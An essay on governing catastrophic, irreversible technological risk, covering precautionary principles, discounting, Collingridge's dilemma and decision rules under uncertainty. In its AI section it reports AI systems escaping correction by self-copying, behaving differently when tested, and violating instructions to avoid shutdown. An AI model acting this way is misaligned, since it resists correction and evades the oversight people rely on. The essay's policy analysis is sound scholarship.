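# Precaution, discounting and international coordination in governing catastrophic and irreversible technological risks

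## Risks that cannot be managed by trial and error

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm severe enough to cripple or end societies. Technologies that pose such risks include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, in the view of many researchers, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governing them involves three subjects, each with its own literature. Precaution concerns acting before harm is proven. Discounting concerns how much weight people today give to later harm. International coordination concerns how rivals can all hold back when each might gain by going ahead alone. All three become harder when the harm would be worldwide and permanent, because people usually make a technology safe by fixing it after it fails.

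### How regulators learn from accidents

Most technologies became safe only after they had hurt people. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators work out the cause, the regulator orders a change to the design or to pilots' training, and later flights are safer. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 put safety oversight and enforcement under a single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that favours regulating AI, such rules and the international protocols that followed contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Engines and navigation also improved over those decades, so the figure does not measure the effect of regulation alone. Still, researchers looking for lessons for AI repeatedly cite this process of learning from accidents. *The Nuclear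 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of that work, describes incident reporting and investigation as crucial to safety gains in both aviation and nuclear power.

Much of the learning comes from small failures. Airlines carefully record faults that killed nobody, and these reveal weaknesses that could combine to cause a crash. Nuclear power offers less to learn from, because severe accidents are so rare that most people who work with reactors never see one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of risk management, explains that the industry compensates with layers of redundant equipment, procedures and training, so that one fault does not spread into a disaster. The industry also learns from disasters. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its rules after the accidents at Three Mile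 Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Even after Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people at the time and is projected to kill 4,000 more through cancer, the world's other reactors and their regulators remained, so the industry could still learn from the accident.

Pollution control has followed a looser version of the same pattern. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road, and the rules to clean them up came later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success, provided the environment can absorb the damage without sudden or irreversible collapse until the rules take effect.

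### Existential risk and unknown odds

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of where trial and error fails. He defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects. It excludes world wars, the Black Death and influenza epidemics, from which humanity recovered. People's attitudes to risk grew out of repeated experience of such events, but with an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Society would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it without ever having seen an example.

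Trial and error can fail even when a catastrophe falls short of extinction, if the catastrophe destroys the institutions that would have learned from it or starts a process that nobody can stop. A technology can also pose an existential risk in its early stages even if it later proves harmless. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

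Past claims give car insurers reliable odds, and economists call this kind of situation risk in the narrow sense. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. The danger from advanced AI looks more like Knightian uncertainty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), who make a legal argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty to regulate AI, report that there is no scientific consensus on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They add that most of the experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. These experts say the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be dismissed. Bostrom would still have decision-makers use their best subjective estimate, but others doubt that such a number means much without data behind it.

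*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three cases in which experts raised the possibility that research itself could cause extreme harm: the first experiments in recombining DNA in the 1970s, later work to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. The two kinds of biological research stopped under moratoria while experts assessed them. The early DNA work and the colliders then went ahead without disaster. This may show that careful assessment in advance can replace trial and error, but it could also mean that the assessments were close to worthless and humanity was lucky. The article leaves both readings open.

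### The arithmetic of hazard

Small risks add up when people run them for long enough. The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. If the period consists of n short intervals, each with a chance H/n of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is therefore 1 − e^(−H).

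At a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12 after a year, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the world has survived the months before. After ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent. Under any constant hazard, however low, the probability eventually approaches 100 percent. A falling hazard can keep it much lower. If the rate starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year, H never exceeds 0.24 and the probability stays below 22 percent, however long the period. Much of the argument over dangerous technologies is about whether the hazard will fall and what would make it fall.

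Forty years without an accident is only weak evidence against a hazard of a few percent a year, which would be intolerable if the accident allowed no recovery. Even if the true hazard were 7.5 percent a year, the chance of forty years without an accident, e^(−H), would be about 5 percent, since the cumulative hazard H would be 0.075 × 40 = 3. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody has a well-founded hazard rate to put into this formula, so the result is only as reliable as the guess.

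### Three kinds of irreversibility

A step or harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost far more than avoiding it. The clearest kind of irreversibility is physical, and extinction is the extreme case because no later spending or change of mind can repair it.

Practical irreversibility arises when a technology has spread too widely, or too many people depend on it, for anyone to withdraw it. Open-weight AI models are a clear example. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone can run and alter a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that drew on over 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading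 "internationally and irreversibly" once the model is released, and describes its safeguards as relatively easy to remove. People could in principle delete every copy, but nobody knows where all the copies are.

Economic irreversibility comes from sunk costs, which cannot be recovered by changing course. Building a power station or a data centre creates sunk costs, and so does regulation. Companies build compliance departments, governments set up agencies, and investors drop projects that may never return. Bengio and colleagues warn in the same assessment that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, arguing that restrictions on what companies may release could grow into a permanent expansion of government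 power over what people build and publish. Such restrictions are not always permanent, however. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software, and court rulings and executive decisions later lifted the restrictions. Bad rules can be hard to repeal, but they are usually easier to reverse than an extinction. Even so, an argument from irreversibility is incomplete if it considers only the lasting effects of the technology and not those of regulation.

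### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why regulators often act at the wrong time. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but too little is known then about its harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

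The second half of the dilemma has several causes. Companies, workers and customers come to depend on the technology and resist its removal. Competition narrows the range of designs until rivals only try to improve the same one. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In Collingridge's example, planners built power stations just in case demand for electricity grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. He found the least flexibility in technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, has at least the high capital costs, with hundreds of billions of dollars in announced spending on data centres.

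History does not support the strongest form of the dilemma. New technology often causes harm through familiar mechanisms, as when a new factory emits a known pollutant, and regulators can then act early. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the hardest cases were those in which the mechanism of harm was itself new. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments later restricted them by treaty. The article also counts AI among the hard cases, because the term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" can easily apply to the wrong ones.

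To limit the harm from mistakes, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several options open, prefer small units and low fixed costs, watch for errors and correct them quickly. He thought society should avoid decisions that did not allow this gradual approach. This is sensible advice for most technologies, and much of it amounts to better trial and error. It helps less with a technology whose first serious mistake might leave no chance of recovery. The advice to avoid such decisions still applies, but it is hard to follow when a competitor is already going ahead.

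### Why AI might fit, and who disagrees

The case for placing advanced AI in this class rests mainly on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that companies might build autonomous systems that pursue unintended goals, and that these systems could escape human correction by copying themselves across servers and gaining money and influence. They judged, rather than calculated, that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

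*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that more severe incidents and shorter response times undercut the learning by doing that institutions have relied on. Small failures may also be less informative than they are in aviation, because leading AI models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which aircraft parts cannot do. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists and other experts, adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, in which policymakers need evidence but may get it too late to act on it. It calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to better tests, incident reporting and monitoring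 after release.

There is still disagreement about how close the danger is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. By July 2026 the UN panel saw growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions, including laboratory cases in which systems did so to avoid being shut down. None of these cases was a near miss for an irreversible loss of control, and the two sides disagree about whether they are the same type of failure.

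Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known critics of the idea that AI poses risks that cannot be managed by trial and error. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies and meet catastrophic risks mainly with resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. They think that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They use computer security as their model. Worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and people responded with better patching, testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without limiting access to computers. They accept that the transition was painful and that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. But the internet survived the worms, so the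 example supports their case only if people could also survive and study the worst AI accident.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the underlying assumptions that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that control will suffice without alignment, meaning without AI systems whose goals match what people intend. *The Stories We Govern By* describes a middle position without endorsing it. On this view, most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible, so society could improve its safeguards step by step before the systems become dangerous enough to do irreversible harm. That would make trial and error workable again, provided that the early failures resemble the later ones and leave enough time to respond.

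Even someone who thinks an unrecoverable accident is unlikely has to decide how to respond to the risk. Should governments act before there is proof, and if so, by what rule? How much should harm to people decades or centuries ahead count against benefits given up today? And who has to act, when a company or country that holds back alone may just let a rival take the lead?

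## What precautionary rules say, and whether they forbid everything

The precautionary principle, the best-known answer to whether governments should act before there is proof, is a family of rules. Under the weaker ones, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm, while under the stronger ones it is a reason to take them. The idea took shape in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance, in response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. It has since spread to treaties and national laws, and the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, puts the number of definitions at more than twenty.

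### Three slots to fill

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three-part structure in all of these definitions, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) built on his analysis. The damage condition sets how bad the possible harm must be. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence must link the activity to the harm. The remedy is the response when both conditions hold, which could be anything from a ban to more research. The philosopher Per Sandin adds a fourth element, which is whether the rule requires the remedy or only permits it.

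| Rule | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vorsorgeprinzip*, West Germany, 1970s | Damage to air, forests and sea | Suspicion, with inconclusive evidence | Ban or limit the suspected substances |
| North Sea declaration, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | Less than clear proof of a causal link | Control discharges where necessary |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures because of the uncertainty |
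| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Brent Blackwelder's testimony to the US Senate, 2002 | Significant damage to other people or future generations | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prevent the activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

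The Rio wording, which almost every government accepted, is the standard weak version. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, mentions cost, and rules out only one reason for delay, "lack of full scientific certainty". Turner and Hartzell point out that a government can do nothing and still comply, as long as it gives some other reason.

The weak version is less trivial than it looks, because regulators have often used a lack of proof as an excuse for not acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger to the lungs until there was proof, by which time it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, also thinks the weak version has more force than it seems to. He reads it as a rule for choosing decision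 rules, under which governments should not use any that stall when the science is uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis can stall if officials rely on it alone, because it needs probabilities that they may not have.

The Wingspread statement, drafted by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists at a conference in Wisconsin, is the standard strong version. It drops the limit to serious damage and does not mention cost. Turner and Hartzell ask whether a gardener with a little weed killer poses a "threat of harm", which the statement leaves unclear. The statement also does not specify who should pay for precautions, or what to do when a measure that protects the environment harms human health. Turner and Hartzell conclude that every attempt to make the wording more precise makes the rule less plausible. Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, went further.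 Read literally, his version requires complete proof of safety, which Kaivanto notes is a higher standard than criminal courts use.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He objected to the strong version, not the weak one. Under the strong version, regulators must act on any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this rule "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Regulation also creates risks, so a rule against creating risks rules out regulating too.

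Regulation can do harm in three ways. It can take away benefits, as when long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also delays good ones, and patients die waiting. It can replace one danger with another, since a country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. It also costs money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein's example of a limit on arsenic in drinking water shows how the cost of a regulation could itself lead to deaths. The stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between six and just over a hundred lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death, by lowering incomes, ranged from $7 million to $50 million, which implies that the limit would have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. On balance, it might have saved many lives or lost some. Sunstein did not endorse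 any of these estimates, and the link between regulatory spending and deaths is disputed. But his argument requires only that such deaths be possible, because a possible harm is enough to trigger the strong version of the precautionary principle.

He attributed the principle's popularity to psychology. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to think nature is harmless, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The principle seems to give clear guidance when people consider only one danger, but the contradiction appears when they consider the others too.

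The argument also applies to AI. A government might ban the training of more capable models because one could escape human control. But the ban might delay medical advances, and people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. It might also let a less careful company or country take the lead and build the same dangerous system with fewer safeguards. Since both allowing the training and banning it risk serious harm, the strong version forbids both.

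If a ban delays new medicines, a great many people could die, but humanity would survive and could still develop the medicines later. A careless rival who ignores the ban, however, could cause the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. A precautionary rule can deal with the first problem by counting only catastrophic harm, but that doesn't address the second.

### Higher bars for harm and evidence

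Many defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a rule that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and the harms from acting and from not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher David Resnik proposed a more moderate rule, which calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He considered a threat plausible if there were scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a good explanation of how it would come about, and he didn't require an estimate of its probability.

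A precautionary rule needs some bar for how plausible a catastrophe must be. Manson showed why with what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify precautions. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelief leads to eternal punishment. But there might just as well be a god who punishes people for believing out of caution. Likewise, any precaution might conceivably end in catastrophe, so the principle counts against every precaution it recommends.

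Requiring that a harm be plausible before the rule applies excludes far-fetched scenarios, but Steel points out that the rule still contradicts itself when a precaution's side effects meet the same standard. The danger from a careless rival probably meets it, since companies and countries are already competing to build advanced AI. Turner and Hartzell note that if the standard is raised so that the rule applies only when the evidence is strong, the rule no longer covers the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

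Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to address. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs may also help resistant bacteria spread. Steel rejects this approach because decision-makers who followed it would ignore a known harm, which is the habit Sunstein criticised.

### Steel's test of consistency

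Steel's own answer is to make a precaution's side effects part of the rule. His first test is consistency, which means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. His second is efficiency, which means that he prefers the cheapest of the precautions that pass the first test. He calls the two tests together proportionality. To apply them, a government first decides what harm it wants to avoid, then sets the required level of evidence as low as it can without making the rule contradict itself.

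Steel's main example is climate policy. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Unchecked greenhouse gas emissions qualify, because they could severely harm many millions of people. By the estimates Steel uses, a carbon tax would leave the world economy 1 to 3.5 percent smaller by 2050. That loss is real but not catastrophic, so the rule supports the tax without also recommending against it. Steel's tests can also show that the principle does not justify a drastic measure, such as a pre-emptive war, if every version that recommends the measure also recommends against it.

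For AI, a ban in one country would fail the test if it could plausibly let a rival take the lead and cause the catastrophe. A limit that all the leading developers accept, or a safety test that delays a developer by a few weeks, is much more likely to pass. This reply seems to me the most useful because it shifts the argument from whether to be cautious to which precaution to take.

The tests depend heavily on the meaning of "catastrophe", which Steel does not define precisely. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book, asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The same problem would arise with AI, where people disagree about whether losing the lead to a rival country would be a catastrophe or a setback. The review also objects that Steel counts the same harm two or three times. He wants cautious standards in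 the science, caution in choosing the rule, and a cautious rule, so a new crop or chemical could face extra suspicion at each stage.

### Gardiner's core cases

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction by keeping the principle to a narrow set of cases. His "core" principle uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under four conditions:

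1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. Sunstein himself later accepted something similar in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), which proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this principle, regulators facing catastrophic risks with unknown probabilities might do best to eliminate the worst case.

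Steel argues that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nobody disputes that a government should take a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, but real policy usually involves harder trade-offs. The philosopher Greg Bognar adds that ordinary calculation gives the same answer in Gardiner's cases if all outcomes are treated as equally likely, which would make a special precautionary principle unnecessary.

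Advanced AI does not fit the conditions well. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains that a halt would delay. A halt in one country does not guarantee a safe minimum if development continues elsewhere. A worldwide halt that everyone could verify would come closer to meeting the conditions, but people who expect great benefits from AI would still reject the second one.

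### Ruin as a class of its own

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also limit the principle to special cases, but apply it very strictly there. They are concerned with ruin, the total and irreversible failure of a system. They argue that nobody should take an action that might severely harm public health or the environment globally without near-certainty that it is safe. They hope to avoid paralysis by leaving ordinary risks to ordinary methods.

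They give two reasons. One is that ruin becomes almost certain if people keep taking small risks of it, as with any constant hazard. The other is that the harm from ruin may be infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh even a small chance of it.

The first reason does not apply if the hazard is brief or falls quickly enough. Many supporters of AI development expect the danger to be temporary, while their opponents expect each more capable model to bring new danger.

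The second reason leads to paralysis again. Suppose that going ahead with a technology carries a 10 percent chance of ruin and holding back carries a 0.001 percent chance, perhaps because the technology could have prevented some other disaster. If ruin has an infinite cost, both options have an infinite expected cost, so expected cost gives no basis for choosing between them. The sensible response is to choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, but that requires comparing probabilities, which the demand for near-certainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

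Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can overlook that nobody recovers from ruin. This supports giving ruin much more weight than a large but recoverable loss, though it does not show that banning a technology is always the way to make ruin less likely.

### How often precaution was needless

Critics also say that precaution leads governments to spend money and give up benefits to avoid dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles.

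A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later research had shown with at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the researchers judged the risk to be real, and in another third they found the evidence unsettled. They excluded others because no regulator had acted, as with the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

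Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe the four:

- In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return.
- In 1976, the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed to cause cancer in people.
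- The US Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

The swine flu programme is the closest of the four to a case of catastrophic risk. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million people received one before the programme ended. Some people died as a result of the vaccination campaign.

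The programme was unnecessary in hindsight, but that does not make the decision to run it foolish. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a repeat, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the probability of a repeat was above about 3.5 percent, leaving aside harm from the vaccine itself. One government adviser suggested the more cautious option of making the vaccine and storing it until the threat became clearer, but the head of the Center for Disease Control thought that distribution would then take too long.

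Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that they reached this conclusion by classifying many uncertain risks as "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to more than 30.

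The figure of 4 out of 88 can't be treated as the error rate of precaution, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, and nobody has counted all the precautionary rules that governments have made. Such a list would also probably omit medicines that were never developed because of a rule. The review shows that many famous examples of needless precaution are weaker than critics claim, but it provides little evidence about technologies that could cause extinction, where there is no past record to search.

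### The proactionary and innovation principles

Some critics want a rival principle, such as the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle, which starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He observes that the most useful inventions were often poorly understood when they were new, so demanding proof of safety might have stopped them. Under his principle, governments should judge risks by science instead of popular fear, count the benefits lost through a restriction as well as its direct costs, and keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.

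Much of this is compatible with Steel's approach, since Steel and More both favor proportionate measures and count the harm that precautions do. They differ over work that nobody can prove safe or harmful. More would let it go ahead, which is reasonable if people can correct mistakes later but dangerous otherwise.

A group of European industrial companies began promoting the innovation principle in 2013, asking European Union institutions to assess and address the effect of every new policy on innovation. Kaivanto reports that some see it as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralise the precautionary principle. The European Commission has since adopted a version of it, mostly as a commitment to make laws friendlier to innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, proposed a stronger version in 2019, arguing that speculative worries should not hold back the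 concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this the mirror image of the strictest precautionary rules.

He argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both come down to weighing two possible mistakes. A regulator can restrict something harmless or allow something harmful. In his model, the regulator should restrict a technology when the evidence is at least L times as likely if the technology is harmful as it would be if the technology were safe, where

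L = (probability of safe ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of wrongly restricting ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a technology is harmful, and that the loss from wrongly allowing it would be 1,000 times the loss from wrongly restricting it. Then L is 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1, and the regulator should restrict the technology unless the evidence favours safety by more than ten to one. If no available study could produce evidence that strong, the regulator should restrict it without waiting. Kaivanto calls this a "red light" and identifies it with weak precaution. If the loss from wrongly allowing the technology would be only ten times as large, L is about 10, and the regulator should allow it unless the evidence of harm is strong. When L is so high that no likely evidence would justify a restriction, the light is green, as the weak innovation principle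 recommends. The regulator waits and monitors under an amber light, which covers the cases between red and green.

The model also helps explain why arguments about AI become polarised. If people think the science cannot distinguish safe systems from harmful ones, their decision no longer depends on evidence, only on whether L is above or below 1. A small disagreement about costs can then lead one person to red and another to green. The strong versions of the two principles cannot be reconciled, because supporters of one believe that no other benefit can outweigh safety, and supporters of the other believe the same about the freedom to innovate.

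For products with a known use, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under a regulator's supervision. Their small scale limits the harm from a mistake while the regulator and the developer learn. He does not think this case extends to the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, because they have so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can list the costs needed for his decision model. He also concedes that opposing groups would dispute almost every number in the decision model, including the probabilities.

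## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Kaivanto's decision model requires a probability that the technology is harmful, and the people arguing about AI do not agree on one. Decision theorists have developed several rules for such cases. Some ignore probabilities, while others use a range of them. A made-up example makes the rules easier to compare.

A government must decide whether to let a new technology proceed or to pause it. The technology is either benign or dangerous, and nobody knows which. The numbers measure how good or bad each outcome would be for society.

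| | Technology is benign | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +1,000 | −10,000 |
| Pause | +100 | −200 |

### Four rules for one decision

Expected value is the standard rule when people know the probabilities. The government multiplies each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the higher total. If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, the totals are

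Proceed: 1,000(1 − p) − 10,000p = 1,000 − 11,000p

Pause: 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p

Pausing has the higher total when p, the chance of danger, is above 900 ÷ 10,700, or about 8.4 percent. If p is 5 percent, proceeding is worth 450 and pausing 85. If p is 20 percent, proceeding is worth −1,200 and pausing 40.

Maximin does not use p. The worst result of proceeding is −10,000 and the worst result of pausing is −200, so a government that follows maximin pauses, even if the chance of danger is only one in a million. The rule only requires people to rank the outcomes from best to worst, which makes it attractive when they know little else.

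Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If the technology turns out to be benign, a government that paused has lost 900. If it turns out to be dangerous, a government that proceeded has lost 9,800 compared with pausing. Pausing has the smaller maximum regret, so the government again pauses. Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes account of lost benefits. If a benign technology were worth 15,000 instead of 1,000, the regret from pausing would rise to 14,900 and the government would proceed, whereas under maximin it would still pause.

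Maximin and minimax regret can also give different answers about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, fail, or make no difference because the lake will recover anyway. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Treatment could end in both, a total of −17, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But the regret from failing to save a lake that could have been saved is 7, while the regret from a useless treatment is 5, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

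The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a fourth rule, maxmin expected utility, for people who can narrow down a probability but cannot settle on one number. The government works out each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities it finds reasonable, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose it thinks the chance of danger is between 1 and 20 percent. The lowest expected value is −1,200 for proceeding and 40 for pausing, so it pauses. If research ruled out any chance above 5 percent, the lowest values would be 450 and 85, and it would proceed. The rule is equivalent to expected value when the range is a single number, and to maximin when the range is 0 to 100 percent.

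Many people act as if they feared the worst probability in a range. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber describes a classic experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they must bet on. No single probability can explain this, since anyone who thinks the second urn has fewer red balls than blue should prefer that urn when betting on blue. Farber suggests that such caution may be irrational in a laboratory but reasonable outside it. If two scientific models produce completely different results, the truth may well be something that neither model includes.

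### When the pause can end in disaster

Now suppose there is a third possible state, in which pausing leads to disaster. A careless rival might build a dangerous version first, or the technology might have prevented some other catastrophe. In this state, proceeding is worth +1,000 and pausing is worth −12,000.

Maximin now favours proceeding, because the worst result of pausing is −12,000 and the worst result of proceeding is −10,000. Minimax regret also now favours proceeding, because the largest regret from pausing has become 13,000 while the largest from proceeding is still 9,800. Neither calculation depends on how likely the third state is. If the failed pause had a payoff of −9,999 instead of −12,000, maximin would favour pausing again. If both options could end in extinction, maximin would rank them equally. Sunstein's paralysis objection also arises because each option carries its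 own possible catastrophe.

Expected value changes more gradually. If q is the chance that the pause leads to disaster, pausing is better when

p > 8.4 percent + 1.13q

A 1 percent chance of a disastrous pause therefore raises the threshold for pausing from 8.4 to about 9.5 percent, and a 5 percent chance raises it to about 14 percent. Maxmin expected utility is also less sensitive than maximin to far-fetched scenarios. Under this rule, a government that puts the chance of danger between 1 and 20 percent would still pause unless it thought the chance of a disastrous pause could exceed about 10 percent.

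### The conditions for maximin, and Harsanyi's objection

John Rawls, the best-known defender of maximin, did not consider it a general rule. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he used it to argue about what people would agree to if they had to choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. Gardiner took the first three of his four conditions from Rawls: no reliable probabilities, little interest in further gains, and unacceptable dangers in the other options. Rawls wrote that maximin works best when all three hold to a high degree.

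In an example from Gardiner that Sunstein quotes, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, the second option seems sensible because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

The pause in the made-up example meets Rawls's conditions only if society cares little about the difference between 100 and 1,000. If the pause could also lead to disaster, it would fail them regardless, because it would no longer guarantee a tolerable minimum.

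Rawls described a difficulty with maximin. Suppose one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second because its worst outcome, 1/n, is better than 0. When n is a million, following maximin means giving up a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agreed that this becomes irrational at some point, but replied that his theory of justice was not meant for such abstract cases. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and defended the standard without relying on the rule.

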